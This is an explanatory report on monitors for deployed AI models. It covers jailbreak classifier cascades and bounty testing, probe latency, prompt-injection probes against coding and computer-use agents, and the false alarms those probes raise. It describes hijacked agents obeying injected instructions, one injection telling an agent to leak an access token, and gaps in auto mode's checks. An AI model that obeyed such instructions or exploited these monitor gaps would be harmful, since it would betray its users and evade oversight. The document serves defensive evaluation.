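Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the first generation to 0.05%. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where Anthropic's rebuild of the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of production queries and the two designs without a probe refused slightly fewer than the final system. The 0.05% figure includes every query the system flagged. Anthropic describes these as harmless, but some may have been real attacks. The system refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

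### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as a success if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

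In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, no method succeeded on all eight questions, which is what Anthropic means by saying that no tester had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. One method, which took 30 hours to develop, succeeded on at least six. It seems to meet the definition given elsewhere in the paper, where a universal jailbreak is one that works on a majority of the target questions.

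The result also depends on who tested the system. Testers in the bounty programme didn't find a method that got all eight questions answered when they attacked the cascade of two language models, either. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A similar effort might succeed against the version with a probe.

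The counts also don't show that adding the probe made the system safer. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, we would expect 198,000 attempts to produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be chance. Even at the first-generation rate, the expected number is only 3.7. The evidence better supports the claim that the probe saved a lot of compute without an obvious loss of protection.

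The claim doesn't cover attacks that extract the answer to just one dangerous question, which could be enough for a particular user. It also doesn't cover cyberattacks or indirect prompt injection, which the tests didn't include. And it depends on the software around the classifiers working. During development, Anthropic found that bugs in its infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

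### How much a probe slows the model

The compute a monitor uses is separate from the delay it adds. A large classifier running on its own chips may use a lot of compute without adding delay if it finishes before the system needs its result. A tiny probe can add a noticeable delay if the model has to stop for it at every token.

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measures how much a small attention-based probe slows the company's Ling-3.0-flash model. The tests used prompts of 8,192 tokens, replies of 1,024 tokens, and up to 32 simultaneous requests. The probe increased the time between reply tokens by 0.18% to 0.47%. Scoring the prompt as well increased the wait for the first token by about 0.9% to 2.3%, though at some loads this increase was smaller than the variation between repeated measurements.

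Lin and colleagues report somewhat larger delays for PGuard on three Qwen models, where it increased the wait for the first token by up to 3.6% and the time per token by up to 3.1%. The probe's arithmetic accounts for a small part of the delay. Much of the rest comes from starting many tiny operations on the graphics chip and making that chip wait for the main processor. Before optimization, the version that keeps running averages reduced the tokens produced per second by 4.6% to 5.3%. Merging operations, sending scores out in the background and scoring only at intervals cut that loss to between 1.5% and 2.0%.

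Copying activations inefficiently can make a model much slower. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) tested systems that copy the activations of every layer to the computer's main memory. One simple method made the model wait for each copy, and every token took five to eight times as long. The paper's own software kept the increase below 10% at up to 16 requests per second. A probe can avoid most of this copying by running on the same chip as the model and sending out only its scores.

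Probes also save memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small Llama model with a probe needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of graphics memory. With a separate guard model running first, the total was 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes, depending on the guard.

### What a second check adds, and whether the reply must wait

A separate text classifier takes longer than a probe because it has to process the text from the beginning. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a classifier built for speed, which reads up to 4,096 tokens and answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". Its median time per check was 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the load, and 90% of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays to and from the classifier, which apply if it runs as a separate service. For other guard models, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites measurements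 from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

In a cascade, only escalated exchanges wait for the slower classifier. If its check takes 60 milliseconds and the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay is 3.3 milliseconds, though each escalated exchange is still delayed by the full 60. These delays add up over an agent's run. An agent that makes 50 tool calls, with a 60-millisecond check before each one, waits three extra seconds. A cascade that escalated only two of those calls would add 0.12 seconds.

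Whether the user notices a delay depends on when the check happens. A separate classifier can read the prompt while the main model is processing it, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a small one need not delay the first token. The suffix probe and the retrained layer do delay it, because the main model has to read the added question. Probes have the advantage in checking replies, because they can produce a score as the model writes each token, while a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

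The operator then has to decide whether to show the reply while the classifier checks it. If the reply keeps streaming, the user doesn't have to wait but may read something harmful before the classifier finishes. Holding back the whole reply prevents this but makes every user wait. If the system pauses the stream only when the first check flags something, as OpenAI's does for GPT-5.6, most users never wait for the second check.

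*SentGuard* (2026) offers a compromise for text classifiers by checking the reply after each sentence and holding the newest text in a buffer until the check finishes. The model keeps writing during the check, so most of the checking time overlaps with generation. Stopping harmful replies early also saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply, depending on the test set.

An early flag limits what the user can read even without a buffer. Of the harmful replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text and 92% within the first fifth. In the remaining 8%, at least a fifth of the reply could have reached the user before the probe flagged it, and more could have followed while the classifier ran.

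Anthropic has published no measured delays for its cascade. The 2025 study discusses delay without giving figures, and neither the paper on the final system nor the company's announcement reports how long the probe or the Haiku classifier takes. Customers therefore can't tell from the roughly 1% increase in compute how much longer an escalated reply will take.

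## How much do probes reduce successful attacks on deployed agents?

In Anthropic's tests, prompt-injection probes cut the success rate of attacks on its Opus and Fable coding agents by 60% to 90%. They helped much less with Claude Sonnet 5 against a strong attacker, and usually made little difference for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When allowed 200 attempts, the strong attacker still succeeded in nearly every coding scenario. Most of these figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with each new model.

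### What Anthropic has disclosed

The earliest results date from the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when Anthropic described classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context. They look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a web page, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find one. Anthropic compared them with older safeguards from the preview of its browser extension.

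By September 2026, Anthropic was running prompt-injection probes in many of its products, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The probes inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, a flag adds a warning to the agent's context, but the agent can still continue.

Anthropic doesn't state in its descriptions what the probes take as input. The name suggests activations, because the company's researchers use "probe" for the activation monitors in their jailbreak cascade. But Anthropic's engineers write that the Claude Code probe scans tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. If this is literally true, the agent's model has no activations for the text yet, so the probe might read a separate model's activations or the text itself. The engineers may also have described the order loosely, since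 a system could run the agent's model over a tool output, read the activations and insert a warning before the model writes its next action.

The attack rates below therefore show what a monitor on tool outputs can achieve when combined with a warning. They aren't evidence that reading activations works better than reading text.

For the Opus 4.5 launch, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The old safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%. Three other Claude models had rates of 12.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved ones.

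For the improved safeguards, Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the intervention that guides the model after a detection. It tested the two changes together, so some of the gain may have come from a better response to attacks that the old classifiers already caught.

### Attacks on coding agents

The most detailed tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 per model.

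Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, again using those 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the September tests. "Thinking" is Anthropic's term for the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The last column gives the number of scenarios in which the stronger Shade succeeded at least once with the probes on.

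| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 0.42% | 84.94% | 17.00% | 40 of 40 |
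| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 0.20% | 40.30% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 |

An attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Opus 5 appeared robust against the older version of the Shade attacker, but attacks by the newer version succeeded more than 90% of the time. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding test.

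The probes' proportional benefit was steadier for some models. They cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate by 78% against the older attacker and by 77% against the stronger one. For Opus 5 with thinking, the cuts were 85% and 80%. This could be because the probes detect something common to most injections, or because Gray Swan never trained Shade to get past them. Anthropic reports that the older attacker trained against earlier Claude models, but doesn't say whether those models had probes running.

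The test favours the attacker in other respects. Shade trains on the same scenarios it will face, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught. For these reasons, Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to reach such high rates.

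How much a lower success rate helps depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who sends one message to many agents needs only a few to obey. If the stronger attacker's rates for Fable 5.1 applied to a message read by 1,000 agents, the probes would reduce the number hijacked from about 570 to about 130. That would be a large reduction in harm, but 130 hijacked agents would still be enough for this attacker.

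Probes help less against an attacker who can keep trying one target. With probes, the stronger attacker still broke 36 Fable 5.1 scenarios, down from 38 without them. If every attempt had the average chance of success, the attacker would need about two attempts without probes and about eight with them. Eight attempts may be enough to get someone noticed in a company's email system, but they would be easy to make on a public website that the agent visits every day.

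An attack's chance of success varies a lot from one scenario to another. With the probes on, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had that same chance, a scenario would have about a 1.6% chance (0.9795²⁰⁰) of withstanding all 200 attempts, and the attacker would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It broke only 18, with an average success rate of about 4.6% in those. A customer whose agent works in a setting like one of those 18 therefore faces more risk than the overall rate of 2.05%.

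### Missed attacks and ignored warnings

Because the probe only warns the agent, an attack can succeed in two ways. The probe may miss it, or the agent may obey despite the warning. Let a be the success rate without probes, d the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probe flags, and w the share of those that the warning stops. If the attacks are the same in both runs, the success rate with probes is

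a × (1 − d × w)

For Opus 5 with thinking and the stronger attacker, the probe cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, which means it prevented about 80% of the attacks that would have worked. That figure is the share of those attacks the probe flagged multiplied by the share of flagged attacks the warning stopped, so each share must be at least 80%. Both could be about 89%, for instance. An operator would want to know which is lower, because retraining the probe won't help if the agent ignores its warnings.

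The card's results on prompt injection also leave out the probes' false-alarm rate. A probe that gave the agent warnings on half of all harmless web pages could reduce successful attacks as much as a far more precise one.

On Sonnet 5, d × w was only 0.19 with thinking and 0.07 without. This may be because Sonnet 5 already resisted the more obvious attacks. The attacks that still worked may have been the least conspicuous, so a probe would probably miss them too.

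That can't be the whole explanation if Shade used the same attacks on both models. With thinking off, 17% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with the probes on, and 15% would have failed even without probes, so at most 32% can have gone unflagged. Yet 37.51% of attempts on Sonnet 5 succeeded. Either the probes flagged fewer attempts on Sonnet 5, or Sonnet 5 followed some injected instructions after a warning.

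Sonnet 5 doesn't seem to ignore warnings in general. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, described below, the probes cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 without thinking from 4.86% to 1.04%. If the probes do read activations, each model might need its own version, and Sonnet 5's version could be worse at recognising these coding attacks. Anthropic hasn't given a reason for the difference.

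### When an older model answers

The results for the newer models are harder to interpret because an older model produced many of the responses. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 run with separate misuse classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cyberattacks and biology. When the cyber classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Fallbacks were very common in the coding tests, perhaps because many of the attacks resemble hacking. Among requests that received a valid response in tests with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks.

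The drop in attack success from 9.26% to 2.05% for Fable 5.1 comes mostly from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Without probes, attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In that test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8 and the overall success rate was 56.87%, so attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

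These zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the cyber classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left the milder ones for Fable 5.1. In the browser tests described below, eight attacks succeeded without a fallback.

Fallbacks still created a problem, because a safeguard against misuse sent injected instructions to a model that was more likely to follow them. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The problem didn't appear in a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, where the success rate was 0.06% when a fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

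Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the probes' effect more clearly, because the tests used the older Shade without fallbacks. For Opus 4.8, the probes cut the attack success rate by 70% with thinking (from 7.03% to 2.09%) and by 76% without it (from 17.44% to 4.11%). Both reductions are based on hundreds of successful attacks.

The July results for newer models are based on far fewer successful attacks. With probes, the attack success rate for Opus 5 with thinking fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, or from about 45 successful attempts to 14. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11, but chance could easily explain changes this small.

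The fallbacks probably also explain why Opus 5 seemed to get worse between the two cards. Without probes, the same attacker's success rate against Opus 5 with thinking on rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The September figure includes responses from Opus 4.8, so it is closer to what a customer would experience.

Gray Swan found that the July runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because the default setting in Anthropic's API had changed. It fixed this for the September card. The error affects the July "without thinking" figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but not the July figures for Opus 4.8.

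The correction mattered most in computer use. Without thinking or probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.39% of the time in the July figures and 3.57% in the corrected September figures. Fallbacks probably didn't cause this increase, because the rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18%. The corrected figures suggest that reasoning helped Opus 5 resist attacks in computer use, much as it helped Qwen3-8B in the tests by Jia and colleagues. However, Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking than without it against the stronger coding attacker.

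### Agents that operate a computer

In computer use, the agent clicks and types in a graphical interface as a person would. Anthropic again used Shade, this time on 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. The table shows the September results.

| Model | No probes | Probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
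| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The probes could improve little on two of these models because so few attacks succeeded against them. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), and five succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking. The probes had more room to help in the other rows, but only Sonnet 5 without thinking showed a reduction as large as those in coding.

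Opus 4.8 allows a more direct comparison, because the July card reports results for it on both kinds of task without fallbacks. With thinking enabled, the probes cut the success rate of attacks by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of computer-use scenarios broken rose from seven to eight.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the probes help less here. One reason may be that agents working through a screen receive much of their information as screenshots, where planted instructions may be harder to recognise than in text files. The attacks might also look more like normal parts of a web page or program, such as a button or a notice.

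All of these percentages are uncertain because there were so few scenarios. If the attack succeeded on every attempt in just one scenario, it would add 7.1 percentage points to a model's attack success rate. An operator shouldn't read much into a difference as small as the one between 3.57% and 3.29%.

Earlier safeguards also had a limited effect against repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test of Opus 4.6 with thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, percentages that match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

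### Browser tests and auto mode

Anthropic's best results come from auto mode, which is now the default permission mode in Claude Code. It combines the probes with the action classifier described in the first section, which checks the agent's tool calls before they run. In the September browser tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

Anthropic tested newer models in its Claude Cowork product using attacks that professional human testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. It made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, chosen so that the agent always encountered the attack, and a program checked whether each attempt had succeeded. Without the probes or the action classifier, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5, 0.28% against Sonnet 5 and 6.04% against Fable 5. With auto mode on, the only successful attempt was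 against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

Auto mode had made an even larger difference in July, when Anthropic tested it in 129 environments. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08% against Opus 4.8 with thinking, and from 29.7% to zero against Mythos 5.

These tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the probes. Anthropic compared models that had neither safeguard with models that had both, and published no results for the probes alone. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so a customer deciding whether to turn on auto mode would need to see results for the probes alone compared with results for the probes plus auto mode.

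A result of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 110 environments were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, a 95% confidence limit would still allow attacks to succeed in up to about 2.7% of those situations. Making ten attempts in each environment doesn't lower this limit much, because attempts in the same environment are likely to succeed or fail together. The testers also wrote the attacks against an older model, so the zeros are weak evidence about an attacker who develops new ones with auto mode running. Anthropic called this evaluation adaptive in July but dropped the word from its September description.

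Combining the two monitors makes sense because an attack has to get past both. For example, if the probe and its warning stopped 80% of attacks and the action classifier stopped 90% of the rest, 2% would get through.

That calculation assumes that the attacks the probe misses are no harder than average for the classifier to catch, but some may be. If a planted instruction resembles an ordinary step in the user's task, the probe may not flag it, and the resulting tool call may look like something the user wanted.

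When Anthropic described auto mode's design, the action classifier also didn't check Claude Code's file reads or its edits to files in the user's project. Checking routine edits would slow the agent down, and users can review them later through version control. But if an injected instruction only asks the agent to alter a project file, the probe is the only one of the two monitors that examines the attack before the edit.

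Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in August 2026 with an attack that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

### Newer models and other companies

Claude Opus 5.5, released after these tests, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. Matching Opus 5 still leaves a lot of room for successful attacks, given how often the stronger Shade succeeded against it. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious user requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so progress against injection doesn't guarantee progress against misuse.

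Fable 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September rates for Fable 5.1 may not apply to it, particularly since they depended heavily on which older model handled the fallbacks.

Measuring how much probes reduce successful attacks requires testing the same agent with its probes on and off, which comparisons between companies don't do. In the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Opus 5 ran without its probes, while Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's public service, which may have had extra safeguards running. The gap therefore suggests that Opus 5 itself was better at resisting those attacks, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's activation classifiers help.

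Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many requests for help with cyberattacks the company's Gemini probes missed, whereas Anthropic measured how often an agent carried out an attacker's instruction. These rates can differ widely. A probe that misses 10% of attacks could leave an agent with an attack success rate well below 10% if the agent resists most of the attacks the probe misses, or a much higher rate if the agent obeys injected instructions despite the warnings.

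## How many false alarms do probes raise, and what do they cost?

Nearly all of an injection probe's alarms on ordinary web pages are likely to be false, because injections are so rare there. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every injected page it caught. In tests on six open models, probes trained in the usual way flagged about 31% of normal tool outputs at their default threshold, and better training examples cut this to about 6%. A false alarm does very little harm if it only triggers a warning, but it can waste hours of an agent's work if it stops the agent.

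### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose an agent service processes a million tool outputs, and 100 of them contain an injection. A probe with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of these. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in six is real. The general formula is

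share of alarms that are real = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of items that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This share is called precision. When attacks are rare, f matters much more than d. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add five real alarms, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

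False alarms also add up over a long session. If an agent reads 200 harmless tool outputs and the probe's errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per output gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A 0.05% rate gives a 9.5% chance.

### How rare injections are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common injections are on the open web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million URLs. Site operators had written about 80% of these. The study's wider collection contained 15,387 injections. Many were defensive, such as requests that AI systems not reuse personal information, and only 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts.

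The true rate is probably higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents. Google searched several versions of the same public archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even if all injections had grown that fast, there would be only about 11 per million pages.

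Attacks are rarer still on GitHub, where coding agents read text that anyone can post. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. It found 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43, or about one per 3.3 million items examined, were attacks on someone else's agent.

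Some operators face a higher risk than the average. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that projects use to sort issues, review code or run automated tests. One was an instruction for the agent that looks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini CLI project to copy an access token to a place where it could leak.

Injections are much more common in job applications, where applicants have an obvious motive. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 resumes. More than 90% of these injections contained no instruction and only added material such as extra skills. Based on the published shares, about 0.07% of all resumes contained a hidden instruction.

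The table shows how many false alarms a probe would raise for each injection it caught, if it detected 95% of injections in every setting.

| Setting | Injections per million items | False alarms per catch, 1% rate | False alarms per catch, 0.05% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes, all hidden injections | 10,300 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Resumes, hidden instructions only | 700 | 15 | 0.7 |
| The example above | 100 | 105 | 5 |
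| Web pages | 8 | 1,300 | 66 |
| GitHub, attacks only | 0.3 | 35,000 | 1,750 |

A probe's false-alarm rate also varies with what the agent reads, because some harmless text resembles an attack. When Google searched the web for common injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo ran a similar search on a month of GitHub text. After they filtered out the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English (such as "return exactly") and 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks. An agent that handles security reports would read far more text like this than one that answers office email.

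### What a probe can mistake for an attack

The examples used to train a probe can also cause false alarms. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that operated websites. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks and added an injection to one step of each, as a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text or in a tool output. The AUROC was 0.998 for the banner probe, but only 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool outputs. Catching 95% of the injections in tool outputs would have meant false alarms on 84% of the harmless steps.

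Li and colleagues then tried to pass the same tests without the model's activations, by training a classifier on four numbers: the position of the step, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This classifier scored 1.000 on both kinds of text injection. The fourth number guarantees that result, because an injection always makes the prompt longer. An operator monitoring live traffic couldn't calculate it, because there would be no clean version to compare. The perfect score shows that a classifier can pass this test without recognising an injection, but it doesn't prove that the probes relied on length.

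More worryingly, when the researchers inserted harmless text of roughly the same length as the real injection, the probe for page text scored the harmless text higher in 70% of the test tasks. The probe for tool outputs did so in 85%.

The banner probe needed a different check, because a banner drawn on a screenshot adds almost no tokens to the prompt. The researchers replaced the banner's words with gibberish, keeping the length, position, font and colour. The probe still separated these banners from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998, but it did not separate them from real attacks (0.489). The wording did seem to have some effect, since the real attack scored higher than a banner with a harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. Still, a probe like this might flag many ordinary notices and advertisements. The test covered only one model, 20 tasks and five harmless instructions, so it can't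 show how common the problem is.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

In a larger study, Kale and Vishwanath tested six open text models, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. Position and text length alone scored 0.91 to 0.98 AUROC in the standard test, so the researchers created harder examples.

In one of their cases, the agent opens a bill the user asked it to pay. An attacker has added a block of text, formatted as an important message from the user, that requests a payment to the attacker's account. The researchers compared this attack with four alternatives at the same moment in the same task. The clean twin is the bill without the attack. The harmless look-alike keeps the formatted block, but it says only that a planning review has moved to Friday. The harmless instruction is a plain sentence meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The plain-text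 attack contains the attacker's request without the special formatting, so it is the only alternative a probe should flag.

They first tested a standard probe built with Dong and colleagues' method, then trained another with matched examples. For each formatted attack in the training data, they added a clean version and a look-alike, both labelled harmless, and a plain-text version labelled as an attack. They also added the other moments from runs without an injection. After these additions, position and formatting no longer predicted the label.

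The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data, although the test used different tasks.

| Text the agent has just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
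| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, matched training removed most of the false alarms, and the probe still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. The matched probe also used a different kind of linear classifier, but that difference explains only a small part of the improvement. When trained on the standard data, the same kind of classifier flagged 59% of the clean twins and 95% of the look-alikes.

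Each kind of harmless example mainly reduces false alarms on its own kind. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes, down from 96%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Timing also mattered, since the probe still flagged 45% of twins when the researchers instead added the same number of clean examples from other moments. A developer therefore needs to run the same tasks with and without attacks, because a random sample of harmless text won't help as much.

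Matched training worked less well for formatting that the harmless training examples didn't include. When harmless notices followed "TODO:" or a fake system-message label, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding harmless look-alikes in every attack format to the training data.

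Matched examples also cut a simple text classifier's false-alarm rate on look-alikes from 81% to 4% in familiar applications, so the benefit isn't specific to activations.

### How many second checks this takes

Kale and Vishwanath estimated the burden on an operator who sends every flagged output to a slower second check. They assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, which is close to the rate for resumes but far above the rate for web pages. They compared the default threshold with two stricter ones, each meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. They set one using traffic from the applications in the training data and the other using traffic from the application under test. Neither needed labelled attacks from the test. The last two columns count only attacks that the agent obeyed.

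| Applications and threshold | Checks per million, standard | Checks per million, matched | Obeyed attacks caught, standard | Obeyed attacks caught, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default | 315,000 | 74,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Familiar, training traffic | 20,000 | 21,000 | 79% | 95% |
| Familiar, own traffic | 18,000 | 31,000 | 86% | 94% |
| New, default | 290,000 | 41,000 | 100% | 88% |
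| New, training traffic | 60,000 | 37,000 | 80% | 82% |
| New, own traffic | 23,000 | 21,000 | 87% | 74% |

At the default threshold in familiar applications, checking each flagged output for one second would take about 88 hours per million outputs with the standard probe and 21 hours with the matched one. Fewer attacks would hardly reduce the standard probe's workload, because only 10,000 of the million outputs contain attacks, while about 305,000 are false alarms.

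Changing the threshold reduced the number of checks more than changing the training data did. With a threshold set on the training applications' normal traffic, the standard probe needed only 20,000 checks, because most clean twins scored below it. The matched probe needed about as many checks but caught more of the attacks that the agent obeyed. Most of the improvement in detection came from the new classifier, which caught 91% of these attacks with standard training data but needed 45,000 checks.

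At this stricter threshold, matched data still reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 22% with the standard probe to 2%, but it made little difference for harmless instructions (14% with the standard probe and 12% with the matched one). The best choice therefore depends on how much instruction-like text the agent reads. If half of all normal tool outputs contained a harmless instruction, the standard probe would require a projected 611,000 checks per million outputs at the default threshold in familiar applications, and the matched probe 191,000. With a threshold set on the application's own traffic, the standard probe would require fewer checks than the matched one (44,000 against 111,000) but would also catch fewer attacks.

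A threshold intended to flag 1% of normal traffic can flag much more. The researchers set one such threshold using half of an application's user tasks and tested it on the other half. With the matched probe on Gemma-4-31B in familiar applications, it flagged 16% of normal outputs. An operator should therefore check the threshold on traffic that wasn't used to set it.

### Results in new applications

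In new applications, matched training kept false alarms low but made some attacks harder to detect. At the default threshold, the matched probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean twins, it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

Many of the missed attacks would have done no harm because the agent did not obey them. With the threshold set on the new application's own traffic, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 8% of the attacks that the matched probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The gap was also large for three other models. But gpt-oss-20b obeyed 21% of the missed attacks and 29% of those caught, so the missed attacks were nearly as dangerous as the average attack on that model.

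The evidence that matched training reduces false alarms is stronger than the evidence that it improves detection of dangerous attacks. In familiar applications, the detection figures for attacks the model obeyed are based on only 48 to 163 attacks per model. With the threshold set on training traffic, the matched probe had a statistically clear advantage over the standard one on three of the six models.

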